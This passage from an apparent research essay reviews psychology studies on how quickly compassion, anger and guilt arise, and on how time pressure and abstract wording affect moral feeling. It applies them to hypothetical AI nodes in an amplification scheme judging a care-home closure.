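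The preparation session is a better guide to how long compassion takes to arise when someone first hears a story. Each story lasted 60 to 90 seconds. The experimenter then asked the volunteers how it made them feel, and they later tried to bring those feelings back. Ruth's letter takes about as long to read as one of these stories took to tell. On this evidence, C2 could feel compassion within a minute or two of starting the letter, and it would spend nearly all of that time reading.

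Eight seconds could still matter, because C2 reads about 32 words in that time and would be a couple of sentences past Joan before its compassion reached full strength. If the next letter is a complaint about parking, the feeling may never reach full strength. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who led the research group, told Marziali that he worried about such abrupt juxtapositions in the news. C2 could avoid the problem by stopping for ten seconds after the sentence about Joan, which a 15-minute budget allows.

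### Guilt, remorse and grief

Some emotions seem to need far longer. People can feel guilty for days or grieve for years, and it is natural to suppose that a 15-minute node would miss most of this. Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014), in *Which emotions last longest and why*, asked 233 Belgian high-school pupils to recall recent emotional episodes and estimate how long each had lasted. The study covered 27 emotions, nine for each pupil. Half the pupils counted an emotion as over when they first stopped feeling it, and the other half when they had fully recovered from the event. These are the median durations for some of the emotions closest to the care-home case:

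| Emotion | Until it first stopped | Until full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Compassion | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Admiration | 1.5 hours | 5 hours |
| Guilt | 4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Gratitude | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| Anger | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Sadness | 48 hours | 120 hours |

Every figure is longer than 15 minutes, so an emotion that begins at a node would usually outlast the job. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because each median is based on only about 36 episodes. The estimate for full recovery from anger is even shorter than the estimate for the first break in it, which is possible only because different pupils gave the two estimates. Pupils probably also remembered strong episodes better than brief, mild ones.

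Emotions that last a long time can still arise quickly. Four hours of guilt, for example, can begin with a realisation that takes a second. Verduyn and Lavrijsen measured duration from the event that set off the emotion and did not ask when the feeling peaked, so their figures neither support nor contradict premise 1.

They do help to explain what a short time limit might prevent after an emotion has begun. The longest emotions tended to be about events that mattered greatly to the person, and to come with rumination, which means repeatedly going over the event and one's feelings. Together these two factors accounted for 43 per cent of the differences in duration between emotions. Verduyn and Lavrijsen add that some consequences of an important event become clear only with time, which can sustain or strengthen an emotion. A councillor might feel sorry for Ruth at ten in the morning and realise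 only on the drive home that nobody else will know when Joan is in pain. A node that hands in its answer after 15 minutes does not have those later hours to think.

Guilt usually follows an act, and guilt that begins after a node has sent its answer cannot change that answer. A councillor with a day to decide, by contrast, can draft a decision, feel uneasy about it and rewrite it before the vote. People can also feel guilty about something they are about to do, and this might take only seconds. But none of the experiments on onset described here measured guilt, so that speed is a guess.

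Remorse and grief were not among the 27 emotions. Remorse adds to guilt a wish to undo the harm, so it probably takes at least as long to develop. The closest emotion to grief in the table is sadness, which Verduyn and Lavrijsen expected to last because people have to make sense of what has happened and cope with a new situation. But grief is mostly a response to one's own loss. Ruth may grieve for her home and for her breakfasts with Joan. A councillor who has never met either of them would feel compassion for Ruth's grief and perhaps some sadness, but not grief of their own. A node would respond the same way, so its 15-minute budget can hardly be what keeps it from grieving.

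### What a 15-minute node has time to feel

At 15 minutes, premise 1 probably holds for compassion, admiration and anger at a plain wrong. The evidence is strongest for compassion and admiration, because volunteers reported them after stories lasting 60 to 90 seconds. The evidence for anger is weaker, because it comes from how quickly people answered a question about anger, not from how angry they were. Shame, gratitude and contempt may arise just as quickly, but the experiments on onset did not test them.

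The premise may not hold for guilt or remorse. Either might begin within 15 minutes, but both depend heavily on looking back at what one has done, and a node that stops work when it sends its answer has little chance to do that. The premise also doesn't imply that an emotion will reach full strength. C2 might feel some compassion for Joan within seconds, but much less than it would have felt by evening. A short budget could therefore weaken compassion even if it never prevents it.

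Another gap comes from the word "understanding" in premise 1. Suppose page 12 of the care-home file contains a letter in which the county promised the residents a home for life, and page 47 contains a memo showing that officials were already planning to close it. Anyone who put the two together might be angry within seconds. Reading both pages takes less than four minutes, but someone who did not know where to look might have to read most of the file to find them, which would take well over an hour.

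## What deadlines and hurry do to moral feeling

Premise 3 was that a short budget does nothing else that would block a moral emotion. Hurry is the most obvious reason it could be false, because a node working against a deadline may have enough time for compassion to begin but be too rushed to feel it. To test this, researchers have to vary how long people have while keeping the case the same. Psychologists have done this many times, but nearly always to study what people decide. Only one of the experiments described here also had people rate how they felt while deciding.

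### Why haste might put emotion in charge

The best-known theory of time and moral judgement implies that haste makes emotion matter more, which is the reverse of the worry about nodes. The psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed it in 2001. It explains why most people would switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one workman instead of five, but would refuse to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path to save the five. Psychologists call these the switch and footbridge dilemmas.

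Greene's explanation is a dual-process theory, on which moral judgements come from two kinds of mental process. One is fast, automatic and emotional, and the other is slow, controlled and good at adding up costs and benefits. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, set out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. The thought of manhandling an innocent person sets off an alarm-like feeling.
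2. This feeling favours the answer "no". Philosophers call that answer deontological, meaning that it rests on rights and duties rather than on results.
3. To give the utilitarian answer, which saves the most lives, a person must use reasoning to override the feeling.
4. Overriding it takes time.
5. People who have to answer quickly will therefore say "no" more often, but only if the story provokes a strong feeling in the first place.

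If the theory is right, a councillor who had to vote straight after reading Ruth's letter would be more likely to keep the home open than one who had all afternoon to consider what else 1.2 million could buy. The hurried councillor would not necessarily feel more pity, since both might feel the same amount and the hurried one would have considered fewer other uses for the money.

Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, describe two rival theories. Haidt holds that gut reactions settle most moral judgements and that reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards, so extra time should change little. Gürçay and Baron think that the deontological and utilitarian answers come to mind together and compete. If so, there is no fixed sequence of feeling followed by reasoning for a deadline to interrupt.

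### Verdicts under a deadline

Suter and Hertwig gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students. The students read each one at their own pace, usually for 27 or 28 seconds, before the question appeared on a new screen. One group had 8 seconds to answer, with a countdown above the question. The other group had to wait three minutes before answering. Three of the dilemmas involved using force on a victim to save others, for instance by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The hurried group answered "no" to these 52 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for the slow group. The two groups did not reliably differ on the other seven. When the researchers told 80 more students either to answer quickly or to take as long as they liked, the figures for the same three dilemmas were 50 and 32 per cent.

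Greene's theory predicts this pattern. But Suter and Hertwig point out that they did not record emotion, so something else may have produced the fast "no". They also had a third group spend the three minutes on a distracting task and then answer by intuition. Only 31 per cent of this group's answers were "no", the same as among people who had deliberated. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought had controlled the first reaction, but the reaction may also have faded on its own.

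Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, objected that students in the earlier experiment could have used their reading time to decide. In their own experiment, 189 students read text that scrolled at a fixed speed. One group then had about 4.4 seconds to answer, plus two more after a warning. Time pressure again reduced utilitarian answers, but not in the pattern the theory predicted. They fell from 43 to 36 per cent when the harm was deliberate and involved force, and from 54 to 39 per cent when it was a side effect and involved no force. A follow-up with 65 students ruled out the possibility that hurried people just say "no" to everything. Half of them answered questions worded so that "yes" was the deontological answer, and the pattern did not change.

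Koop (2013), in *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions*, tested whether people feel first and then override that feeling by reasoning. He had 91 students answer dilemmas by moving a mouse to a "yes" or "no" box in the top corners of a screen, and recorded its position 100 times a second. If feeling came first, those who gave the utilitarian answer to an emotional dilemma should have started towards "no" and then turned towards "yes". They did not, either in this experiment or in a second one with more carefully constructed dilemmas.

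The largest test on these dilemmas went slightly against Greene's prediction. Tinghög and colleagues recruited 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had 35 seconds to respond to each dilemma, and the other half could not respond until 35 seconds had passed. On average, people gave utilitarian answers 48.6 per cent of the time under pressure and 45.3 per cent with the delay, a difference small enough to be chance. The average conceals some larger differences:

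| Dilemma | Utilitarian answers with a 35-second limit | Utilitarian answers after a 35-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Switch: divert the trolley | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge: push the stranger | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes: divert deadly gas from three patients to one | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat: throw an injured passenger overboard | 46% | 51% |

Hurried people were more willing to push the stranger in the footbridge dilemma, even though it should have been one of the best cases for Greene's theory. The lifeboat result leaned the other way. The same people also chose whether to keep a small sum or give it to charity, this time with either a seven-second limit or a seven-second wait. They gave it away in 44.1 per cent of decisions under pressure and 46.3 per cent with the delay, and this difference was again not reliable.

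*The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* (Persson and Tinghög, 2023) tested whether time pressure changes moral repugnance, the reaction that makes people want to forbid deals between others, such as the sale of a kidney. The researchers expected hurried people to show more of it. The 1,501 participants either had to answer within a time limit or had to wait that long before answering. The time was 35 seconds for longer scenarios and 10 seconds for short statements. People accepted the repugnant but efficient option about 33 per cent of the time under pressure and 31 per cent with the delay, which is not a reliable difference. Average agreement with the statements was about 3.5 on a seven-point scale in both groups. If haste suppressed disgust or outrage, we would expect the hurried group to be clearly more tolerant of such deals.

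Haste did change how the same people divided money. When they could give themselves and a stranger 10 each, or keep 10 and give the stranger 18, 64 per cent of the hurried group chose the equal split, compared with 56 per cent of the others. Persson and Tinghög had predicted this, reasoning that people quickly feel the pain of getting less than somebody else. That feeling is closer to envy than to compassion, and acting on it here cost the stranger 8 and gained the chooser nothing.

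### Punishing cheats and offering help

Anger and compassion incline people to act, so researchers can also look for these emotions in how people treat others. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, used a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. Someone who cheats a cooperative partner gains 20 cents, and the partner loses 10. Each player can then pay up to 5 cents to take away ten times what they paid from the other player. The partners were in fact computer programs.

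In the first experiment, with 206 people, a five-second limit made players who had cooperated less likely to punish a partner who had cheated them. It also made players more likely to punish indiscriminately. In the second, 508 people either decided at once or paused for 30 seconds to think about the punishment, and those who paused punished cheats more. In the third, the researchers told 527 people what to think about during the pause. Those who thought about their own interests punished cheats less than those who thought about fairness.

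These effects were small, and the researchers did not measure anger. Still, the results go against the idea that people act more on moral outrage when they are hurried. The hurried players may have been as angry as the others but less careful about where they directed their anger. The third experiment also suggests that how people use their time matters more than how long they have.

Offers of help went the other way. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, wrote 30 everyday scenarios in which someone is in danger while the participant is busy with an important task. Among 150 people recruited at a Chinese university, those with unlimited time chose to help in 34 per cent of the scenarios. With a limit of 3 seconds the figure was 62 per cent, and with 1.9 seconds it was 69 per cent. A second experiment, with 120 people, varied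 who needed the help:

| Person in need | No limit | 3-second limit | 1.9-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Acquaintance | 62% | 68% | 75% |
| Stranger | 19% | 28% | 35% |

On this evidence, haste makes people more generous, especially to the people they would otherwise help least. However, the help was hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing to provide it. Each of the two options was 20 to 30 words long, so hardly anyone could have read both in 1.9 seconds. The same key always meant "help", and a student with no time to think may just have pressed the key that looked better.

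### The experiment that measured feeling

A deadline could affect a moral verdict and the feeling behind it separately. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (Del Popolo Cristaldi, Palmiotti and colleagues, 2024) measured both. University students worked through 60 life-and-death dilemmas, plus 15 milder ones that the researchers did not analyse. They read each scenario at their own pace, then saw a second screen that proposed killing one person to save the rest. One group of 25 had 8 seconds to read the proposal and answer yes or no, and another group of 28 had no limit. After each answer, the students rated how they had felt while deciding, on one scale from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to activated, which psychologists call arousal.

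| Average rating, from 1 to 9 | 8-second limit (25 people) | No limit (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, trolley-like dilemmas | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Pleasantness, footbridge-like dilemmas | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Arousal, trolley-like dilemmas | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Arousal, footbridge-like dilemmas | 6.3 | 6.3 |

People with a time limit and people without one both found the decisions unpleasant and stirring, and the limit made no reliable difference to either rating. It did not change their choices either. Both groups accepted the killing in 22 per cent of footbridge-like dilemmas, and in trolley-like dilemmas they accepted it in 71 per cent with the limit and 68 per cent without.

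This is the most direct evidence that a deadline does not affect moral feeling, but it is weak. With groups of 25 and 28, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of feeling. The students had also read the scenario before the time limit began, so they may already have felt the emotion by then.

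The scales are a further problem because neither distinguishes compassion from stress. Time pressure is itself unpleasant and arousing. If it made the students more tense but less sorry for the victim, the two changes could cancel out in the ratings. An experimenter who wanted to know whether C2 still pities Ruth would need to ask about pity specifically.

### Hurry without a short budget

People can hurry even when they have time to spare. The students in Suter and Hertwig's study had 8 seconds but took less than 3 on average, so the countdown made them go faster than they needed to. Someone with a whole day may also hurry if the file is long enough or their boss keeps checking on them.

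The most famous experiment on hurry, reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973), had no time limit. In December 1970, John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 seminary students to walk to the building next door and record a short talk. An assistant told some students that they were late and that people were waiting for them, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned.

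| What the assistant told the student | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| You have a few minutes to spare | 63% |
| Please go straight over | 45% |
| You are late | 10% |

The percentages are rough because the groups were small (5 of 8 students, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10), but the overall effect of hurry was statistically reliable. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a wounded stranger. They helped more often than students with a different topic, by 53 to 29 per cent, but this difference could have been due to chance. Several students on their way to discuss the parable stepped over the man.

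Darley and Batson offer more than one account of what those who walked on were thinking and feeling, and the question is open to dispute. The students may not have noticed that anything was wrong. Almost all of them had seen the man, since they mentioned him afterwards as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help. But some said that at the time they hadn't thought of the situation as calling for a moral decision. If so, they made no appraisal of harm that could have prompted compassion.

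Darley and Batson mention another possibility, that hurry delayed the empathy people would normally have felt, so they noticed the man's distress but felt nothing about it until later. Interviews afterwards could not show whether the understanding or the feeling came late.

Other students seem to have felt torn. They arrived looking aroused and anxious, and Darley and Batson conclude that they had decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter depended on them, so helping the man meant letting the experimenter down. Darley and Batson describe this as conflict rather than callousness. On this account, hurrying did not remove the students' moral emotion, but they kept their promise to the experimenter instead of acting on it.

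A node could go wrong in any of these ways. C2 might read Ruth's question about Joan as one more complaint about the move. It might understand the question but start to feel sorry only after sending its answer. Or it might feel sorry at once but cut its answer short because node C is waiting. A prompt to look for serious harm could help in the first case, and a second look at the answer could help in the second, but in the third C2 needs permission to answer late.

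The seminary students had time to stop for a minute or two and risked little except embarrassment by doing so, but a single remark from the assistant was enough to make them hurry. A designer could therefore reduce hurry without extending the time limit, for instance by hiding the countdown, giving each node less to read or not mentioning that anyone is waiting.

The result also qualifies the finding that haste makes people more willing to help. Zhang and Huang's participants only had to press a key, and helping took no longer than refusing, whereas for the seminary students, helping meant arriving even later. A node that attends to Ruth has less time for its answer, so its position is more like the students'.

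### How a delay can weaken anger

More time does not always mean more feeling. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. People usually reject very low offers even though this costs them money, and many researchers attribute this partly to anger at unfair treatment.

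The experiment involved 168 students in Maastricht and a sum of 10 euros. Half of those who received an offer answered immediately. The other half saw the offer, then spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire before answering. According to the earlier working paper by Grimm and Mengel (2010), nobody accepted 1 euro immediately, but 66 per cent did after the delay. For offers of 2 euros, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 per cent. The delay made no reliable difference to acceptance of higher offers. It did not seem to matter whether the questionnaire covered favourite colours, puzzles or opinions on social justice.

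Grimm and Mengel measured the students' choices, not their feelings. The simplest explanation is that the students calmed down, but they may have stayed annoyed and decided that a euro was better than nothing. Only 42 people in each group received an offer, and only some offers were low, so the percentages are based on few decisions.

Other results are mixed. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite earlier studies in which tight deadlines made people reject unfair offers more often and enforced pauses made people accept them more often. Philippsen and colleagues list further studies that found no effect or the opposite effect. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* reports a large internet experiment in which rejections fell after a 24-hour delay when people were playing for lottery tickets with several large prizes, but not when they were playing for cash.

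A ten-minute delay made Grimm and Mengel's students more forgiving, but a 30-second pause made Philippsen and colleagues' players punish more. This may be because the players thought about the punishment during their pause, while the students filled out a questionnaire. Another possible reason is that the students had more to lose, since rejecting an offer meant giving up their whole share.

So in the care-home case, a long time limit could weaken or strengthen a councillor's feelings. A councillor who reads Ruth's letter at ten, spends the day on the accounts and votes at five may be less moved than one who votes at a quarter past ten. Another may keep returning to the letter and grow more troubled as the day goes on. But the players in these games were angry about their own treatment, so we can only guess whether anger or pity on a stranger's behalf would cool in the same way.

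### From seconds to 15 minutes

A 15-minute budget is more than 25 times as long as a 35-second limit and more than 100 times as long as an 8-second one. It is also longer than most of the slow conditions. Tinghög and colleagues made people wait 35 seconds, Suter and Hertwig made them wait three minutes, and Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues let them take as long as they liked, which was about ten seconds. An unhurried 15-minute node is therefore more like the slow groups than the fast ones. Even if an 8-second deadline dulled people's feelings, that would not show that a 15-minute budget does.

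A time limit can be tighter than it looks, though, when there is a lot to read. The footbridge dilemma is about 120 words long, which takes 30 seconds to read at 240 words a minute and leaves 5 of the 35 seconds for deciding. C2 has ten minutes of reading, so a proportionally tight limit would be a little under 12 minutes. C2's 15-minute limit is somewhat looser than that, but the answer has to be written instead of given by pressing a key.

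The laboratory dilemmas were also easier to react to than Ruth's letter. The footbridge text states that the stranger will die, so nobody had to work out that someone would be hurt. C2 has to realise that when Ruth goes, Joan loses the person who understands her. A hurried reader might miss this, just as some of the seminary students did not take in what they were seeing. A deadline could therefore affect people's feelings more when they have to notice the harm themselves than when the text states it. Hurry may also do more damage to people who work at speed for a whole shift, as content moderators do, than to people who are rushed for a few minutes.

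The most important comparison for a designer is between having 15 minutes and having a day with the same material, but none of these experiments made it. The closest are the ultimatum game experiments with delays of ten minutes and 24 hours, where participants only had to understand an offer of a few euros.

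## What abstract wording does to moral feeling

A short time budget also affects what a node reads, because someone has to condense the material, usually into more general words. If general wording were enough to remove compassion, premise 3 would be false even for a node that never hurried. Giving the top node a whole day would not help, because it would still be reading the same 70 words.

### Four versions of one subquestion

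One description is more abstract than another if it fits every case the other fits, plus some others. "A resident" is more abstract than "Ruth", and "a daily meal" is more abstract than "breakfast every morning". Abstraction differs from missing context because it concerns how a text describes its facts, not which facts it includes.

To vary one without the other, an experimenter first has to list the facts that should matter to the decision. Suppose a node must judge how badly the closure would affect two residents, and the list has three entries: they eat together every day, one of them cannot speak, and the other is the one who understands her. The experimenter can then write the subquestion in four ways:

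| | All three facts | First fact only |
|---|---|---|
| Particular wording | Ruth has breakfast with Joan every morning. Joan cannot speak, and Ruth is the one who knows what her gestures mean. How bad would it be to separate them? | Ruth has breakfast with Joan every morning. How bad would it be to separate them? |
| General wording | Two residents share a daily meal. One has no speech, and the other is the one who can interpret her non-verbal communication. How bad would it be to separate them? | Two residents share a daily meal. How bad would it be to separate them? |

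Only the wording changes down each column, and only the facts change across each row. The list leaves out names because calling Ruth Margaret should not change anyone's decision.

A general word is hard to classify when it also removes a fact. C2 wrote that residents "mention friends and familiar staff". "Friends" covers Joan, so this looks like abstraction, but nobody could tell from it that Joan will lose the person who understands her. The experimenter can settle the classification by asking readers whether anyone would find it harder to make herself understood after the move. If people who read the general version answer correctly as often as people who read the particular one, the general wording still conveys the fact. If they cannot answer, the fact is missing, even if the writer only meant to summarise. By this test, C2's answer is a case of missing context as well as abstraction.

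General words can also differ from particular ones in tone. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* gives two descriptions of a woman who cleans her house with an old national flag: "cutting a flag into rags" and "desecrating a national symbol". The second is more abstract and sounds much worse. "Relocation" and "eviction" are both general words for what might happen to Ruth, but readers would react to them differently. An experimenter should therefore ask separate readers to rate the tone of each version and use wordings with similar ratings.

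### Gifts to a named child

Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on charity. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports some of the best-known experiments on it. The researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to complete a survey about technology, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children.

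One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who was desperately poor and faced severe hunger. The other version had statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. The average gifts were these:

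| | Letter about Rokia | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| After the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people less generous to Rokia without making them more generous to anyone else. Two further experiments had similar results. In one, with 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 when the letter described only Rokia, but $1.43 when it also included the statistics. In the other, 165 people first either solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby". Those who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those asked about their feelings, but gifts in response to statistics did not reliably differ between the two groups.

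Small and colleagues concluded that analytical thought weakens sympathy for an individual and fails to create any for a statistic. This would be a problem for amplification, since nodes spend most of their time on analytical work. Node C might read one letter from a resident alongside a page of percentages, much like the people who saw Rokia with the statistics.

The researchers also measured feelings in the first experiment, but the evidence there is weaker. Participants rated how upsetting the situation was, how sympathetic and how touched they felt, how responsible they felt for helping, and how appropriate it was to give. Neither the letter nor the lesson reliably changed the combined rating or any of the five individual ratings. People who read about Rokia gave more money, but the experiment does not show that they felt more compassion.

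Small and colleagues suggest that people may have kept the feelings but stopped relying on them. Among those who read about Rokia without the lesson, people who reported stronger feelings gave more (a correlation of 0.55). In the other three groups the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39. With about 30 people in each group, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, C2 might still feel sorry for Ruth after an hour of arithmetic but leave that feeling out of its judgement.

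### What identification adds besides wording

The two letters also differed in much more than how general they were. Rokia's letter was about one child, included her photograph and promised that the money would change her life. The statistics were about millions of people in other countries whom $5 could barely help. In terms of the four versions, the researchers changed both the row and the column at once.

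Loewenstein and Deborah Small had already tried to remove this problem in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). They pointed out that identifying a victim usually gives people information about the victim, and people may be responding to that information. In their laboratory game, some players lost their money and others could share what they had kept. Players knew the recipient only by a number, which the experimenters either had already drawn or were about to draw. They gave more when the number had already been drawn.

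The two researchers found the same pattern in appeals for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. Gifts were larger when the appeal said a family "has been selected" than when it said a family "will be selected", though neither version gave any information about the family.

If that result holds, people are moved by the fact that a particular person already exists to be helped. General wording can still convey this. "One resident would lose her closest friend" is about an actual person just as much as a sentence with Ruth's name in it. "Residents may experience some loss of social contact" doesn't make clear whether any such person exists, so it might move people less.

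### What the replications found

Later work gives much less reason to rely on the identifiable victim effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The correlation was 0.07 in studies that used a photograph and 0.01 in those that used only details such as a name or an age, although the difference between the two was not reliable. The 0.01 figure is more relevant to a node that reads text.

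FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiments, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and classifies it as failed. Identification accounted for 0.0 per cent of the variation in their results, with a margin of error reaching only 0.3 per cent. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies from the 2016 meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.002 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* lists the effect among those that failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect data.

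The most useful replication for amplification asked people about a sick child whose life depended on a very expensive drug. Some read only about "a sick child", while others also learned the child's name and age and saw a slightly blurred photograph. Everyone was told about the same illness, danger and drug, so this comes close to comparing general and particular wording without withholding important facts. The participants then rated their distress and their "sympathy and compassion" on scales from 1 to 7.

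After exclusions, the study had 1,835 American participants across eight conditions. The child's name, age and photograph made no reliable difference to compassion, distress or the amount people said they would donate. One weakness is that the donations were hypothetical and could not exceed $5. Many people chose the maximum, which could have hidden a difference in generosity, but the $5 limit cannot explain why compassion ratings also did not reliably differ.

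The earlier finding that analytical thought reduces gifts to Rokia is therefore weak, because it depends on an initial advantage for the named child that has not held up. Small and colleagues also doubted that analysis always makes people colder. They mention a study of subsidies for AIDS treatment in which distracted liberals gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness than to other patients, while undistracted liberals helped both groups equally.

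### Compassion for one person and for forty

A summary also merges individuals into a group. Ruth's letter is about two people, but C's answer is about "most residents". Compassion fade is the tendency to feel less, or help less, as the number of people in need grows. According to the psychologist Paul Slovic, one person attracts the most attention and feeling, two attract less, and a large number becomes a statistic. Västfjäll and colleagues argued in 2014 that the decline can begin with the second person.

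The sick-child scenario comes from an experiment in Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* (2005). They compared one child with a group of eight, with and without identifying details. A single identified child attracted considerably more contributions than a single anonymous one, but identifying all eight children increased contributions little or not at all. Kogut and Ritov thought that people see an individual as a coherent whole but don't see a group that way. Other researchers suggest that people turn their attention away from groups to avoid overwhelming distress.

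*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help. The replication with 1,835 Americans found no such decline. People felt about as much compassion for one sick child as for eight. This is still a little strange, since one might expect eight sick children to stir more feeling than one, but it does not suggest that compassion disappears when one victim becomes a small group.

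The proportion of a group affected may also matter. Ten deaths in a village of 200 cause more concern than ten deaths in a country of many millions. C could describe the people affected as "all 40 residents of the home" or as "40 of the county's 3,000 care-home residents". Both would be accurate, but the second might make the closure seem less serious.

But compassion fade depends on the number of people affected, which is a fact about the case rather than its wording. It often accompanies abstraction in a summary, but it is not strictly an effect of abstraction. A node can describe one resident in general terms, or all 40 by name. If an experimenter compared Ruth's letter with C's answer, both the number of people and the wording would change, and the experimenter could not tell which change had reduced compassion.

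### Distance and abstract thinking

Construal-level theory gives a broader reason to expect abstraction to matter. It holds that people think more abstractly about events that are far away in time or space, happen to someone unlike themselves, or are unlikely to happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest may think about love and well-dressed people, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. If the theory is right, a node might think abstractly about a closure planned for next year even with Ruth's own words in front of it.

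Psychologists disagree about how abstract wording would affect moral judgement. *Up Close & Personal* describes one possibility, that abstract descriptions stir less emotion and so make people more willing to accept harm to a few for the benefit of many. If so, a node would be more likely to close the home if the residents were described to it only as "service users".

Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, predicted the opposite. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract, while excuses are usually found in the details. Someone thinking abstractly about the woman with the flag would think of the principle she had broken, while someone thinking concretely might notice that the flag was old and worn out. In two of their four studies, people judged immoral acts more harshly when the acts were distant. The paper also reports more praise for distant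 good deeds, such as adopting a disabled child. In the care-home case, a councillor who thought of closure as "breaking a promise to disabled people" could oppose it more strongly than one who had spent the day reading about boiler repairs.

Two psychologists at Northwestern University tried to build on this result in 2012 and found the reverse. They put some students into an abstract frame of mind by asking why they would look after their health, then asking for the reason behind each reason. They put others into a concrete frame of mind by asking how they would do it, in more and more detail. Both groups then read the same stories, including the one about the flag. On a scale where 5 was the harshest judgement, the abstract thinkers averaged 2.5 and the concrete thinkers 3.7.

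The pattern was the same with stories closer to student life, such as leaving a friend in danger of alcohol poisoning, and with a different way of inducing abstract thought. Abstract thinkers also rated good deeds lower, at 4.0 out of 6, compared with 4.8 among concrete thinkers. The two psychologists then repeated one of the original studies exactly and again got the opposite result. Tal Eyal, who had led the original work, helped them look for an explanation and reran two of their experiments in Israel. One showed an unreliable trend in the same direction as the Northwestern result, and the other showed little effect.

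Calderon and colleagues describe further replications by Žeželj and Jokić in 2014 as partly confirming and partly contradicting the earlier findings. Other studies suggest that distance changes what people attend to more than how harshly they judge. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*, participants near to and far from a wrongdoer judged him equally harshly overall, but the distant ones gave more weight to his longer-range intentions.

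*The Influence of Temporal and Spatial Distance on Moral Judgment* reports that distance in time made undergraduates give more weight to justice and less to care, while distance in space had no effect. A similar shift at a node could leave anger about the county's broken promise intact but weaken compassion for Joan. This is speculative, because the students weighed moral considerations and did not report emotions.

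The theory itself is now in serious doubt. Calderon and colleagues organised a test of it in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. Participants imagined near or distant events, then chose whether to describe actions by their purpose or by their concrete steps. For example, they could describe helping Joan at breakfast as "looking after a friend" or "passing her the spoon".

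Distance in time increased abstract choices by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. On average, people chose 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19 for distant events and 9.1 for near ones. The effect was 0.04 for distance in space, compared with 0.55 originally, and 0.03 for unlikely events. These last two effects could not be distinguished from zero. Participants recognised the distant events as distant, so not noticing the distance cannot explain the small effects.

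Social distance seemed to have the opposite effect, making people choose fewer abstract descriptions, but this effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for how flattering the descriptions were. The abstract descriptions were more flattering than the concrete ones, and people may prefer to say flattering things about those close to them. The same problem could spoil an experiment on nodes. "Supported transition to a community placement" is both more abstract and much more pleasant than "Ruth has to move out", so the pleasantness alone might explain a drop in compassion.

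A separate project had similarly bleak results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports replications of 20 published studies, with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 of the replications failed.

These failures mostly concern the link from distance to abstract thought. That link doesn't matter for an amplification scheme, because its nodes receive abstract text whether or not anyone feels distant from the case. The relevant question is whether abstraction then reduces moral emotion. The four Northwestern experiments on abstract thinking come closer to testing this, but they had only 154 students in total, changed the reader's frame of mind without changing the story, and did not measure emotion. They give some reason to think that abstract thinking makes people judge less harshly, but no direct evidence that abstract wording makes them feel less.

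### When a concrete case reverses the verdict

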